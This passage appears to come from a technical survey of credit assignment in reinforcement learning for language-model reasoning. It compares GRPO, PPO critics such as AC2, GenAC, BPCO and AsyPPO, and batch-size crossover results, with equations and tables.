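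H = −Σ p log p

where the sum runs over all possible next tokens. When Cheng and colleagues ranked tokens from most to least uncertain, the gap was largest for about the top 40%. It was smaller both for the very most uncertain tokens and when they included more of the predictable ones. High entropy is thus a useful but imperfect sign that a token matters, as the long OLMo solution also showed.

### Keeping right and wrong solutions together

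If cancellation matters, how a training program divides its data should matter too. Cheng and colleagues generated 1,024 solutions at a time, eight for each of 128 problems, and made four updates on 256 solutions each. Standard software divides the solutions by token count, which can spread those for one problem over several updates.

In the example above, an update might include both right solutions but only one of the wrong ones. The opening phrase then gets a net +1 instead of 0. The missing −1 comes in a later update, but by then the policy has changed, and clipping may block part of the correction.

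They tried two remedies. One keeps all solutions to a problem in the same update. The other collects solutions until right and wrong ones are balanced enough. The target was an even split for the two larger models and at least a quarter of each kind for the smallest. The scores are averages over six mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Ordinary GRPO | Problems kept together | Balanced rewards | Both |
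|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 31.9 | 33.7 | 35.5 | 36.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 49.1 | 50.2 | 50.1 | 50.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 37.8 | 42.3 | 42.4 | 45.0 |

The largest gain came with the 7-billion-parameter model, but ordinary GRPO training had collapsed on that model, so much of that gain reflects more stable training. Balancing also discards some solutions, so each update needs more sampling. It may help partly by removing groups with identical rewards, which contribute nothing.

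Keeping each problem's solutions together is the cleaner test, because it uses the same solutions and only changes their order. It raised the average for all three models, by 1.1 to 4.5 points. Putting right and wrong solutions into separate updates made performance much worse. Both results fit the hypothesis, but they also fit the simpler explanation that a baseline reduces noise best when the solutions it compares stay together.

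### Training only on uncertain tokens

Training barely changes the probabilities of predictable tokens, so it may not need them. In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) found that over half the tokens in a reasoning model's solutions had an entropy below 0.01. The most uncertain tokens were often words such as "wait", "however" and "suppose", where the reasoning can change direction. They trained models with DAPO, a refinement of GRPO, using only the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy.

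Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 66.6% to 70.7% with a 32-billion-parameter model, from 61.4% to 64.4% with a 14-billion-parameter model, and from 53.7% to 54.2% with an 8-billion-parameter model. Training on only the other 80% of tokens did much worse. The selected tokens within a solution still had equal weight, so the method selects tokens by uncertainty without estimating which choices were good.

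*Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (2026) offers a possible reason. Predictable tokens had nearly the same entropy distribution in right and wrong solutions, but very uncertain tokens were more common in wrong ones. Wang and colleagues attribute their gain to better exploration. Solutions also became longer, by about a quarter for the largest model, which may explain some of the gain.

Two groups repeated the comparison and added a control that trained on a random 20% of tokens. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Is Not Enough*, ran each version three times with a 7-billion-parameter model and tested it on AIME 2024. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Tokens Learn Alike*, used Qwen3-8B and averaged scores across four mathematics benchmarks.

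| Tokens used | Jin and colleagues | Li, Wu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| All | 20.0 | 34.4 |
| 20% with the highest entropy | 21.4 | 34.4 |
| Random 20% | 16.4 | 33.7 |

Both tests confirm that a fifth of the tokens can be enough, but their results differ on whether it matters which fifth. A random subset has the same expected gradient as the full set, up to scale, so theory would predict the near-tie in the second test. The drop in the first test is harder to explain, especially since training on a random 80% of tokens also lost 2.6 points, which seems too much to come from the missing tokens alone.

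Neither test covers the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models where Wang and colleagues found their main gains. On problems with images, Jin and colleagues found almost no difference between training on high-entropy tokens (56.2) and training on random ones (56.0), and both scored slightly below training on all tokens (56.5). Tokens that depended strongly on the image often had low entropy.

### What the two normalisations change

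Original GRPO makes two further adjustments that affect the average update, and Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, were the first to describe both as biases. One is the division of each solution's loss by its length. If b is the baseline, held fixed during an update, the average update then raises the expected value of

(R − b) / length

instead of R. With b = 0.4, each token of a wrong solution gets −0.0004 if the solution has 1,000 tokens and −0.00004 if it has 10,000. The policy therefore learns to keep right answers short and wrong answers long.

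Liu and colleagues argue that this explains part of the growth in solution length that many researchers had taken as a sign of deeper reasoning. When they removed the division, in a variant called Dr. GRPO, wrong answers stopped getting steadily longer and accuracy did not fall. They found the same division in several popular PPO implementations, so the bias isn't specific to methods without a critic.

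The second adjustment, dividing by the group's standard deviation, changes only how much each problem counts, as explained in the first section. With large groups, GRPO raises the average of 2 arcsin √p over problems, where p is the model's chance of solving a problem, while Dr. GRPO raises the average of p. The division makes a small improvement in p count 1/√(p(1 − p)) times as much. This factor is 2 for a problem the model solves half the time and about 4.6 for one it solves 5% or 95% of the time.

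Bay and Yearick calculated the effect of dividing by σ for 215,608 mathematics problems, using the success rates of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. In the limit of very large groups, the division raises the share of the update that goes to problems with success rates below 10% or above 90% from 13.9% to 24.7%. For groups of eight, the rise in their simulation was much smaller, from 14.3% to 17.0%. At that size, all eight rewards would be identical in 44% of groups, which would then contribute nothing to the update, and most of these groups come from very easy or very hard problems.

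*Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) describes a different distortion, which dividing by σ doesn't remove. Among groups with mixed rewards, GRPO underestimates the advantage of right answers on hard problems and overestimates it on sufficiently easy ones. This is because a hard problem yields a mixed group only when the model has been luckier than usual. Without dividing by σ, however, the expected gradient is still correct up to a constant factor if the average includes groups whose rewards are all the same, which contribute nothing to the gradient.

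These biases don't always show up in the scores. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) trained a model with about 1 billion parameters for 80 steps on grade-school problems. Removing both normalisations gave accuracies of 52.9% and 54.4% in two runs, compared with 52.6% for standard GRPO. The average gain was smaller than the gap between the two runs. A length bias has little time to build up when training is this short and the solutions are short too.

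### Hidden credit and explicit credit

Cheng and colleagues did not apply their rollout test to models trained with a critic or with VinePPO's step values, so we can't tell whether a gap of 0.001 is close to what explicit credit would achieve or far below it. Coupling also affects PPO and VinePPO because their tokens share parameters, so better weights would add to the hidden credit rather than replace it.

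GRPO and VinePPO will probably differ when a decisive step is rare. Suppose only one of ten solutions contains the useful substitution from the first section, and three others are right for different reasons. GRPO's updates to phrases that appear in both right and wrong solutions can cancel, but the substitution, the clumsy rearrangement after it and any unusual wording all keep the same positive weight. GRPO needs more solutions to separate them. VinePPO can often identify the substitution from that one solution by comparing nine continuations sampled just before the step with nine sampled just after it.

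Explicit credit should therefore mainly reduce the number of training steps, as it did in the VinePPO experiments, but it requires extra sampling or an accurate critic. A direct test would be to compute separate updates with GRPO, PPO and VinePPO weights from the same batch and starting model, then compare the values of the tokens that each update boosts and suppresses. Cheng and colleagues already used this design to compare GRPO with training on only correct solutions.

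## The critics of 2026 and what made them more accurate

The critic in the VinePPO tests was close to chance at choosing between next steps, but during 2026 several groups trained more accurate ones. With most of these critics, the training algorithm still waits for the final reward that the critic predicts. Wen and colleagues at Stanford instead replaced the reward with the critic's prediction in much of the training.

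### Learning from unfinished solutions

Their method, Actor-Critic with Action Chunking (AC2), works with *chunks* of 10,000 tokens, while a full solution may have up to 50,000. It stores 256 complete solutions, both good and bad, and replaces the oldest ones as training goes on. On a problem where it trusts the critic, AC2 takes four steps:

1. It cuts a stored solution at a random multiple of 10,000 tokens, which may be the very beginning.
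2. The policy writes 16 continuations from the cut and stops each one after 10,000 tokens.
3. The critic reads the text up to each end point and gives it a score from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.1.
4. AC2 subtracts the mean of the 16 scores from each score. The result is the weight on every token of that continuation.

With only four continuations, scored 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.7, the mean is 0.35 and the weights are −0.15, −0.15, −0.05 and +0.35. The continuations don't have to reach an answer. If one finishes early, AC2 uses its real grade instead of the critic's score. The stored beginning is only context and gets no weight.

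This is GAE at λ = 0, with a whole chunk as the action, so the critic's errors can bias the policy.

The critic is the same network as the policy, prompted to predict how much credit the attempt will earn. AC2 trains it to use the text before the cut to predict the mean score of the 16 continuations.

### When AC2 trusts the critic

At first, AC2 runs all 16 continuations of every problem to the end. Their real grades provide the weights and also a check on the critic, whose error is the gap between its prediction at the cut and the mean grade. A problem becomes *ready* when three conditions hold:

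- the critic's last measured error on that problem is below 0.18
- its average error on all problems over the last five training steps is below 0.20
- the policy has solved the problem at least once.

From then on, AC2 uses short chunks for that problem, but it still runs a random quarter of the ready problems to the end as an audit. The first problems became ready after step 7, and by step 200 about 70% of sampled problems were ready.

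The critic's input also includes one of the policy's own successful solutions to the problem, if there is one. Wen and colleagues compared the critic's predictions with and without this reference at four points in training, on about 1,500 partial solutions each time. The reference reduced the prediction error at all four points. It might lead the critic to underrate a sound approach that looks different from the reference, but they didn't test this.

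One flaw in the readiness test is that it checks the critic's prediction at the cut, while the weights depend on how the critic ranks the 16 end points. A critic that predicts only how hard a problem is could therefore pass. If it gave all the end points the same score, the weights would be zero and it would do little harm. A critic that passed the test but ranked the end points wrongly would be harmful.

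### What AC2 gained

Wen and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on about 5,200 olympiad proof problems and tested it on 60 others. A second language model graded the proofs from 0 to 7. GRPO's average score peaked at 18.50% after 120 steps. AC2 passed that score after 90 steps, using 2.5 times less compute to generate text, and later reached 20.57%.

Fewer steps account for a factor of 1.33 in that saving, and less compute per step accounts for the remaining 1.9. Each step took less compute partly because the chunks were short and partly because AC2 generated fewer samples. It generated 3,072 continuations and 192 full solutions per step, while GRPO generated 4,096 full solutions. The comparison leaves out the compute for the critic's scoring and for the parameter updates.

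A control run, Prefix GRPO, also started from stored beginnings but ran every continuation to the end and used its real grade. It performed much worse than AC2 with the same decoding compute, so the stored beginnings alone don't explain AC2's gain.

The saving is better supported than the higher peak. A version of AC2 without audits peaked at 18.66%, and one that refreshed its stored solutions only every ten steps levelled off at 17.90%, slightly below GRPO's best. When only the best of 16 attempts per problem counted, AC2 and GRPO levelled off at about the same score. AC2 therefore seems to have helped the model produce good proofs more often without extending the range of problems it could solve.

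Two changes made AC2 fail. With 2,000-token chunks, it kept pace until step 50, peaked at 16.62% and fell to 13.57% by step 120. This run also allowed cuts at every 2,000 tokens, so the shorter chunks may not be the only cause.

The other change removed the per-problem readiness test, so AC2 used the critic on every problem once the critic's overall error was low enough. The score fell from 13.56% at step 30 to 13.10% at step 40. A similar run with the test reached 15.33% at step 40, when only 18% of its sampled problems had passed. The comparison is short, but it suggests that a critic with a low average error can still be harmful on problems where its estimates are poor.

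### How accurate the scores were

At step 80, Wen and colleagues took 256 ready problems, cut a solution to each partway through and ran 16 continuations from the cut to the end. The critic's prediction at the cut differed from the continuations' mean real grade by 0.211 on average, while the mean of the 16 end-point scores differed from that grade by 0.065.

The 0.211 is above the 0.18 limit that a problem must meet to become ready, probably because a problem can pass on one lucky measurement and then stay ready while the policy changes.

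The error of 0.065 makes the critic look more accurate than it was, because in 91 of the 256 groups every continuation finished within 10,000 tokens. AC2 used only real grades for those groups, so their error was zero by construction. The table separates them from the others.

| End points scored by the critic | Step 40 | Step 57 | Step 80 | Step 160 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
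| Some | 0.188 | 0.066 | 0.096 | 0.079 |
| All | 0.218 | 0.107 | 0.106 | 0.126 |
| All groups together | 0.129 | 0.050 | 0.065 | 0.064 |

When the critic scored at least one end point, the error at step 80 was about 0.10. This is still half the error of a single prediction at the cut, as expected, because averaging 16 scores removes some of the noise and the end points are closer to the final result.

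But an accurate group mean doesn't show that the critic can tell the 16 continuations apart. The more relevant measurement is the correlation between the critic-based weights and the weights from real grades, which was 0.388.

Even a perfect critic would have a correlation below 1, because a real grade also depends on chance after the chunk ends. But 30% of the continuations in this comparison had finished early, and both methods used the same grade for them, which probably raised the correlation. A clearer test would run many continuations from each end point, as in the VinePPO experiments, and check whether the critic ranks the end points correctly.

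### Why the unit is so large

Longer chunks make the critic's task easier because they change the chance of success by more. Changes in the true value over successive stretches of a solution are uncorrelated, so their variances add. If the change over 10,000 tokens has a standard deviation of 0.20 and the variance is spread evenly, the standard deviation is 0.09 over 2,000 tokens and 0.002 over one token.

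Suppose also that the critic's errors at different end points are independent, with a standard deviation of 0.10. The correlation between its weights and the true advantages is then 0.89 for chunks of 10,000 tokens, 0.67 for chunks of 2,000 and 0.02 for single tokens. In practice, continuations of the same beginning share part of their error, and the shared part cancels, so the correlation probably falls less steeply than this, though it still falls as chunks get shorter.

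The smallest chunk for which AC2's critic has successfully replaced the reward is therefore 10,000 tokens, a fifth of the longest solution. This is finer than GRPO, which assigns credit to whole solutions, but much coarser than VinePPO, which assigns it to steps. If a chunk contains a decisive idea of 200 tokens, the other 9,800 tokens get the same weight as the idea.

### Critics that work with the final reward

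Most of the other new critics use λ = 1. The weights on tokens can vary within a solution, but the critic serves only as a baseline.

**GenAC.** An ordinary critic computes its score in a single pass through the network. Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing Value Models Back*, argue that this may be too little computation, and found that ordinary critics with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters had similar errors. In their method, GenAC, the critic writes about 300 tokens of reasoning before it scores each segment of about 120 tokens. It picked the best of eight possible next segments 33% of the time, compared with 20% for an ordinary critic and 12.5% by chance. GenAC averaged 51.9% on six mathematics benchmarks in one run, while three runs of VC-PPO averaged 50.9% and three of GRPO 50.0%. Each GenAC iteration took about 2.1 times as much compute as a PPO iteration. GenAC uses λ = 1,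 so its critic is a baseline that varies by segment, and the critic's better ranking can't change the average update.

**Le Critique.** Judging a move in a half-finished Sudoku requires working out much of the puzzle, so Venkatraman and colleagues show the critic the completed grid, which the policy never sees. In other tasks, the critic sees the correct answer, or the group's other solutions and their rewards. This critic had higher explained variance than an ordinary critic in all four comparisons and led to higher training rewards, with the largest gains in Sudoku. The main experiments use λ = 1, so the critic is only a baseline. In a further test, the team lowered the policy's λ to 0.999888, which reduces the final reward's coefficient to 0.4 at the first of 8,192 tokens. Rewards rose with both kinds of critic, so letting the critic assign a little of the credit seems to have helped.

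Liang and colleagues give their critic other solutions to the same problem, usually one right and one wrong. With Qwen3-4B, this method averaged 50.3% accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 43.5% for ordinary PPO and 45.2% for GRPO. They present the critic as a baseline, but their proof covers only its prediction for the current state. With λ below 1, its predictions for later states would also affect how credit is assigned.

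**BPCO.** *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (Qi, Zhou and Lee, 2026) attributes much of the instability of critics to implementation. An ordinary critic can predict values below 0 or above 1, even though it is estimating a probability of success. Restricting its predictions to the range from 0 to 1 made training stable in a test with λ = 0.99. BPCO also stops rescaling the weights in each batch, because rescaling turns small remaining errors into large updates once the policy is nearly perfect. With one solution per problem, BPCO matched or beat a group baseline that used 16. Both used the same total number of solutions, so each BPCO batch covered 16 times as many problems, which may account for some of the gain.

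BPCO's critic does assign credit within a solution. BPCO's λ grows with length, as in VAPO, but with α = 0.4 the final reward has a coefficient of about 0.08 at the first token, compared with 2 × 10⁻⁹ in VAPO. Giving the critic the reference answer sped up learning on 40,300 problems. On a set of 1,460, accuracy on new problems rose faster but also began to fall earlier, a sign of overfitting. When a language model graded answers against a list of criteria, giving the critic those criteria raised the critic's explained variance but did not improve the policy.

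**EVPO.** Pan and colleagues switch from the critic to the group mean whenever explained variance is zero or below, the point at which their theorem from the first section says that a critic stops reducing noise. The theorem follows from

explained variance = (P − E) / (P + N)

Here P is the variance of the true values, E the variance of the critic's errors, and N the variance due to luck in the rest of the solution. The result is positive only when P exceeds E. In the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, EVPO solved 60% of the test cases, against 31% for PPO and 16% for GRPO. In mathematics the figures were 42%, 37% and 38%, on only 32 test problems. The critic is a baseline throughout. Switching between the two baselines introduces a small bias, because the choice depends on the same rewards from which the baseline is subtracted. TETHER, a method by Venkatraman and colleagues, avoids this bias by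 mixing the two baselines in a proportion fitted to earlier batches.

**AsyPPO.** *Asymmetric Proximal Policy Optimization* (Liu, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2026) replaces the large critic with two small ones and averages their predictions. Each critic trains on a different half of the solutions to every problem, so that their errors differ. Two 1.7-billion-parameter critics could guide a 14-billion-parameter policy, but one alone failed. With two 4-billion-parameter critics, accuracy was about 3 points higher than with GRPO. The published settings use λ = 1, so the averaged prediction is a baseline. AsyPPO also gives zero weight to the 20% of states where the two critics agree most closely. This changes which tokens training reinforces, but it selects them by how much the critics disagree, not by whether the tokens helped.

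### What is left of the case against critics

The newer results show that critics can rank better than the near-chance level seen in the VinePPO experiments. In the tests by Shan and colleagues, even the ordinary critic was somewhat better than chance, and written reasoning improved it further. AC2 goes against the stronger view that a critic can't be trusted without the final reward, at least for long chunks and on problems where AC2 has checked its predictions.

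It remains doubtful whether critics can assign fine-grained credit. GenAC's critic still failed to pick the best of eight segments two times out of three. Some of these failures must involve near-ties, since the reference values came from only 32 continuations each and have standard errors of up to 0.09. But these segments were about 120 tokens long, and single tokens would be much harder to rank.

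A more accurate critic also doesn't guarantee a better policy. BPCO's result with grading criteria is one example, and in the next section's matched comparison, a better-informed critic barely changed accuracy.

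## A matched comparison over more than 1,200 training runs

Most teams compared their new critics with GRPO at a single *batch size*, the number of rollouts in each policy update. Batch size matters because a larger batch averages out more noise but leaves bias unchanged. *Learning Without Critics?* (de Oliveira, Frujeri and colleagues, 2025) concluded that long control tasks still need a critic, because PPO beat GRPO on every task tested except a short one. But the experiments collected rollouts from only eight simulations at a time, so little of GRPO's noise could average out.

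Wei and colleagues at Scale AI varied the batch size, the task and the reliance on the critic together. PPO generally outperformed GRPO with small batches, but GRPO often matched or outperformed PPO with larger ones.

### The design

PPO and GRPO maximised the same objective, which excludes any token whose probability has fallen below half or risen above five times its value at sampling. The two methods therefore differed mainly in how they computed the weights.

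| | Control | Mathematics | Terminal agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Small network | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen3.5-4B |
| Length of a rollout | 5, 25 or 200 actions | Up to 4,096 tokens | Up to 64 turns and 65,536 tokens |
| Rollouts per update | 4 to 65,536 | 4 to 4,096 | 128 to 2,048 |
| Updates | 5,000 | 800 | 200 |
| Runs per setting | 5 | 3 | 1 |

The control tasks were Pendulum, where the policy swings up a pole and balances it, and HalfCheetah, a simulated runner with six joints. Both gave their reward only at the end of each episode. Only 96 of the runs trained language models. Nine of those trained terminal agents, which typed commands into a shell, and hidden tests checked the result.

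PPO used VAPO's length-adaptive λ with α set to 0.1, 0.5 or 1.5. These settings give the final reward a coefficient of about 0.00005, 0.14 or 0.51 at the first token of a long rollout. VAPO set α to 0.05, so it relied on its critic more than any run here.

Wei and colleagues gave PPO and GRPO the same total number of rollouts. PPO sampled one per problem and GRPO up to 16, so PPO's batches covered more problems. The extra coverage probably made little difference, because Bansal, Mohri and colleagues found in *Critical Batch Size for LLM Policy Optimization* that most of GRPO's gradient noise comes from differences between rollouts for the same problem, and that the total number of rollouts is roughly what matters.

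### Alignment, noise scale and the crossover

Let g be the true policy gradient and μ the average of an estimator's gradient over all the rollouts it might sample. *Gradient alignment*, c, is the cosine of the angle between μ and g, so it is 1 when they point in the same direction.

The *noise scale*, v, is the variance of the gradient from one rollout divided by the squared length of μ. McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018) used this ratio in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* to predict the largest useful batch. They expected the ratio to be larger in complex reinforcement learning tasks, partly because of the credit assignment problem.

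A batch of B rollouts gives a gradient equal to μ plus noise. Its component along g averages c‖μ‖, because the noise averages to zero. But the noise makes the gradient longer, and its average squared length is ‖μ‖²(1 + v/B). Dividing the average component by the typical length gives

E[ cos(batch gradient, g) ] ≈ c / √(1 + v/B)

For a small step of fixed length, the expected improvement in reward is proportional to this cosine. A cosine of 0.25 gives a quarter of the improvement of an equally long step along g. Larger batches shrink v/B but can't raise the cosine above c.

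Suppose PPO has both lower alignment and a lower noise scale than GRPO, and leads at small batches. Setting the two cosines equal gives the batch size at which GRPO overtakes it:

B* = (c²_PPO · v_GRPO − c²_GRPO · v_PPO) / (c²_GRPO − c²_PPO)

The next table uses invented values of c and v.

| Rollouts per update | Heavy bootstrapping (c = 0.7, v = 100) | Light bootstrapping (c = 0.95, v = 500) | GRPO (c = 1, v = 1,000) |
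|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| 256 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| 765 | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| 4,096 | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

GRPO overtakes the heavily bootstrapped critic at (0.49 × 1,000 − 100) / 0.51, or about 765 rollouts, and the other critic at about 4,130. If a harder task made all the noise scales ten times as large, both crossover batch sizes would increase by the same factor. A critic at λ = 1 has an alignment of 1, so if it is less noisy than GRPO, GRPO can approach it but never overtake it.

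### Where GRPO caught up

The scores below are average accuracies on five mathematics benchmarks and average rewards, in per cent, on two terminal benchmarks.

| Task | Rollouts per update | GRPO | PPO, α = 0.1 | PPO, α = 0.5 | PPO, α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 4 | 40.3 | 42.4 | 43.0 | 41.5 |
| | 16 | 43.3 | 44.7 | 45.2 | 44.3 |
| | 64 | 44.9 | 45.9 | 45.7 | 45.8 |
| | 256 | 46.5 | 46.0 | 47.3 | 47.2 |
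| | 1,024 | 48.3 | 46.3 | 48.1 | 47.9 |
| | 4,096 | 48.1 | 46.9 | 48.2 | 48.1 |
| Terminal | 128 | 29.1 | – | 33.8 | 32.0 |
| | 512 | 32.9 | – | 37.5 | 38.8 |
| | 2,048 | 38.9 | – | 39.1 | 38.5 |

In mathematics, the best PPO setting led GRPO by 2.7 points with four rollouts per update and by 1.9 points with 16. With 1,024 rollouts, GRPO led PPO with α = 0.1 and α = 1.5 and tied with PPO at α = 0.5. With 4,096, it led only the heavily bootstrapped version and tied with the other two. Wei and colleagues counted a difference as a lead only if it was more than twice its standard error.

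Part of PPO's advantage at the smallest batch may come from getting a training signal more often, rather than from finer credit. With four rollouts, GRPO sampled two solutions to each of two problems. If the model solves each problem 20% of the time, the rewards match within both pairs in 46% of batches, and GRPO learns nothing from those batches. PPO's critic can still provide a weight for every solution.

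For terminal agents, the gap closed at 2,048 rollouts, the largest batch tested. Each setting had only one training run, so the standard errors cover only variation between evaluations of the same trained model. A second training run could change the gaps, though PPO led in all four comparisons at the smaller batches.

Batch size may partly explain why Hu and colleagues preferred λ = 1 for the policy while Yuan and colleagues preferred a lower value. In the mathematics runs, heavy bootstrapping was the first to lose its advantage as batches grew. But it had already fallen behind light bootstrapping at 256 rollouts, fewer than the 512 in VAPO's updates. The longer solutions in ByteDance's experiments may have made a low λ useful at larger batches.

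### Longer rollouts and noisier gradients

In the control tasks, GRPO generally needed larger batches to catch up as rollouts grew longer. "GRPO from 256" below means that GRPO led at 256 rollouts and at every larger batch size tested.

| Task and number of actions | PPO, α = 0.1 | PPO, α = 0.5 | PPO, α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, 5 | GRPO from 4 | GRPO from 4 | GRPO from 4 |
| Pendulum, 25 | GRPO from 256 | GRPO from 1,024 | GRPO from 1,024 |
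| Pendulum, 200 | GRPO at 65,536 | Tie at 65,536 | Tie at 65,536 |
| HalfCheetah, 5 | GRPO from 16 | GRPO from 16 | GRPO from 16 |
| HalfCheetah, 25 | GRPO from 4,096 | Tie at 16,384 | PPO still ahead |
| HalfCheetah, 200 | Tie at largest batch | PPO still ahead | PPO still ahead |

There is a mathematical reason to expect more noise in longer rollouts. Without a baseline, the gradient from one rollout is the final reward times the sum of H terms ∇ log π, one for each action. Each term averages to zero given everything before it, so the cross terms between different actions vanish. If the average squared length of each term is at most C and the reward lies between 0 and 1, then

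variance ≤ C · H

*The Optimal Token Baseline* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares this sum to a random walk and notes that a single noisy reward then multiplies every term.

The bound allows the noise scale to grow in proportion to length but doesn't require it, and it doesn't determine how the size of the true gradient changes. With 5, 25 and 200 actions, GRPO's measured noise scale was 13, 447 and 533 in Pendulum, and 144, 1,949 and 4,032 in HalfCheetah. It rose each time, but very unevenly. The eightfold increase from 25 to 200 actions raised it by a factor of only 1.2 in Pendulum and 2.1 in HalfCheetah.

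Mathematics and terminal work differ in much more than length, so the later parity for terminal agents can't be put down to length alone.

There are also ways to reduce this noise without a critic. Li, Xu and colleagues give each token position its own baseline, a weighted average of the group's rewards. A solution gets more weight if its token gradients up to that position are large. With four solutions per problem, the method matched the performance of groups of 32 and used over 65% fewer tokens. Wei and colleagues tested only the ordinary group mean.

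### Which way the average update pointed

*A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* reported in 2018 that learned value estimators failed to fit the true value function. Wei and colleagues measured how much such errors change the gradient's direction. They froze policies at points during the control runs and estimated each true gradient from about two million rollouts. They then computed PPO's and GRPO's gradients from the same smaller batches.

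The cosine formula was accurate at smaller batch sizes. With c and v estimated from batches of 65,536 rollouts, its median error was 0.003 in HalfCheetah and 0.015 in Pendulum.

In HalfCheetah, every PPO estimator had lower alignment than GRPO from update 500 onwards. PPO had the lower noise scale in 66 of 90 comparisons. In the other 24, PPO had lower alignment without a lower noise scale, so the formula favours GRPO at every batch size.

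Heavily bootstrapped PPO lost more alignment as training went on. One possible reason is that the true gradient shrinks as a policy nears its best performance, while the critic's errors do not shrink as fast. If the bias is perpendicular to the true gradient and half as long, the alignment is 0.89. If the true gradient then shrinks to a third of its length and the bias stays the same, the alignment drops to 0.55.

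More rollouts would not correct an alignment below 1, so these measurements are direct evidence that a critic can assign credit wrongly on average. GRPO gives every action in a rollout the same weight, and its average gradient direction is still correct if it doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Distinguishing between actions within a rollout therefore doesn't guarantee better average credit. But alignment is a single number for the whole gradient, so it can't show which actions received the wrong weights.

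A critic can help even when it doesn't change the average direction of the updates. In the control tasks, PPO with λ = 1, which uses the critic only as a baseline, scored within 0.004 (on a scale from 0 to 1) of PPO with α = 1.5 at every batch size. The light bootstrapping with α = 1.5 seems to have added little.

The formula doesn't explain every result. For HalfCheetah with 200 actions, a noise scale of 4,032 gives GRPO a cosine of about 0.97 at 65,536 rollouts, which leaves PPO almost no room to do better, yet lightly bootstrapped PPO still led at that batch size. The 4,032 comes only from checkpoints before each run levelled off, and the noise may have been higher later in training. The two methods may also have reached different policies, which measurements on a fixed policy can't capture.

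Wei and colleagues estimated c and v only in the control tasks, with small networks and one run per setting. In mathematics, they measured gradient cosines at two checkpoints, but only to check the group sizes. Language-model training uses the AdamW optimiser, which does not step exactly along the gradient. The language-model scores are consistent with the account, but nobody has measured whether a critic changed the direction of the average update in language-model training.

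### A critic that could see the answer

In the main language-model runs, the critic received information that the policy did not: the reference answer and a worked solution in mathematics, and the grading tests and target state in terminal tasks. Wei and colleagues also trained mathematics models with an ordinary critic, using α = 1.5.

After the first 100 steps, the critic given the answer had an explained variance of 0.97 at the last token, compared with 0.53 for the ordinary critic. Yet accuracy on held-out problems differed by at most 0.9 points at every batch size from 16 to 4,096. The five-benchmark average differed by at most 0.3 points.

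The improvement may have helped so little because it came mostly towards the end of a solution. The two critics had almost the same explained variance near the start, and the gap grew as the solution progressed. By the last token the model has already written its answer, so a critic with the reference only has to compare the two. This removes noise from the weights on the final tokens, but those tokens are often predictable and have small gradients. The choices that decide the solution usually come earlier, where seeing the answer gave the critic little or no advantage.

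A critic that judges early steps better could therefore still help, although the test shows that a large gain in explained variance can leave accuracy almost unchanged. Wei and colleagues didn't run an ordinary critic on the terminal tasks, so it is unknown whether PPO's lead there depended on the hidden information.

### Compute, learning rates and the missing rollouts

A critic adds training compute but can reduce the amount of sampling needed. On terminal tasks, PPO with α = 0.5 scored 33.8 with 128 rollouts per update, using an estimated 91 GPU-hours. GRPO needed 512 rollouts per update and an estimated 342 GPU-hours to score 32.9. These estimates exclude the critic's pretraining, which took about 50 GPU-hours and was shared across all the PPO runs. Adding all of it to this one run would raise PPO's total to 141 GPU-hours, still less than half of GRPO's.

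The critic was worth using only at small budgets. At 2,048 rollouts, GRPO matched both PPO versions with 18–29% less compute. In mathematics, GRPO reached its best average at 1,024 rollouts, using less compute than any run with a larger batch.

The crossover points also depend on the training schedule. All batch sizes within a task used the same number of updates and the same learning rate. A mathematics run with 4,096 rollouts per update therefore trained on 1,024 times as many solutions as one with four. The comparison between PPO and GRPO is fair at any one batch size, but larger batches scored higher partly because they used more data.

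*When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues for comparing batch sizes at equal numbers of solutions and adjusting the learning rate to the batch size. When the learning rate rose with the square root of the batch size, GRPO learned about equally well per solution with batches of 512 to 8,192. Doubling the batch from 1,024 to 2,048 at a fixed learning rate made GRPO need 67% more solutions to reach the target score.

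Noise also averages out over successive small updates, as McCandlish and colleagues point out, but a consistent bias does not. With more updates, GRPO might catch up at smaller batches. The crossover at 1,024 rollouts in mathematics was measured with 800 updates at one learning rate, so it isn't necessarily a fixed property of the task.

The critic may also change with the batch size. In PPO runs by Li, Wang and colleagues, the policy's gradient norm fell roughly as the inverse square root of the batch size, as expected when noise dominates the gradient, but the critic's gradient norm barely fell. Larger batches may therefore help the two networks to different degrees. The crossover formula treats the critic as fixed, so it omits this effect.

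Wei and colleagues did not test VinePPO or any other method that samples continuations from the middle of a solution. Before clipping, VinePPO has an alignment of 1, like GRPO without division by the standard deviation, and its extra sampling lowers the noise scale. The formula would therefore predict a better update from VinePPO at equal batch sizes, but not necessarily at equal compute. In the eight-step example from the section on VinePPO, the continuations contain about 40 times as much text as the solution, so GRPO could generate a batch about 41 times as large with the same amount of sampling. VinePPO would then give a better update only if it cut the noise scale by more than that factor.

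## How a token's weight reaches the computations before it

Gradient alignment reduces a whole update to one number, so it doesn't show which computations the update strengthens. To find them, we have to follow the gradient of one token's log-probability back through the network. Part of this gradient flows to earlier positions, so a weight on a late token also trains the earlier computations that that token's prediction depended on.

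### The route through attention

A transformer keeps a vector, the hidden state, at each position in the text, and every layer updates it in two stages. Attention collects information from earlier positions, and a feedforward network then processes the result. For the first stage, position k computes a *query*, and each position t up to k supplies a *key* and a *value vector* (unrelated to the value of a state). If uₜ is the value vector from position t, attention produces

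oₖ = Σₜ αₖₜ uₜ

The attention weights αₖₜ sum to 1 and are larger where the key matches the query.

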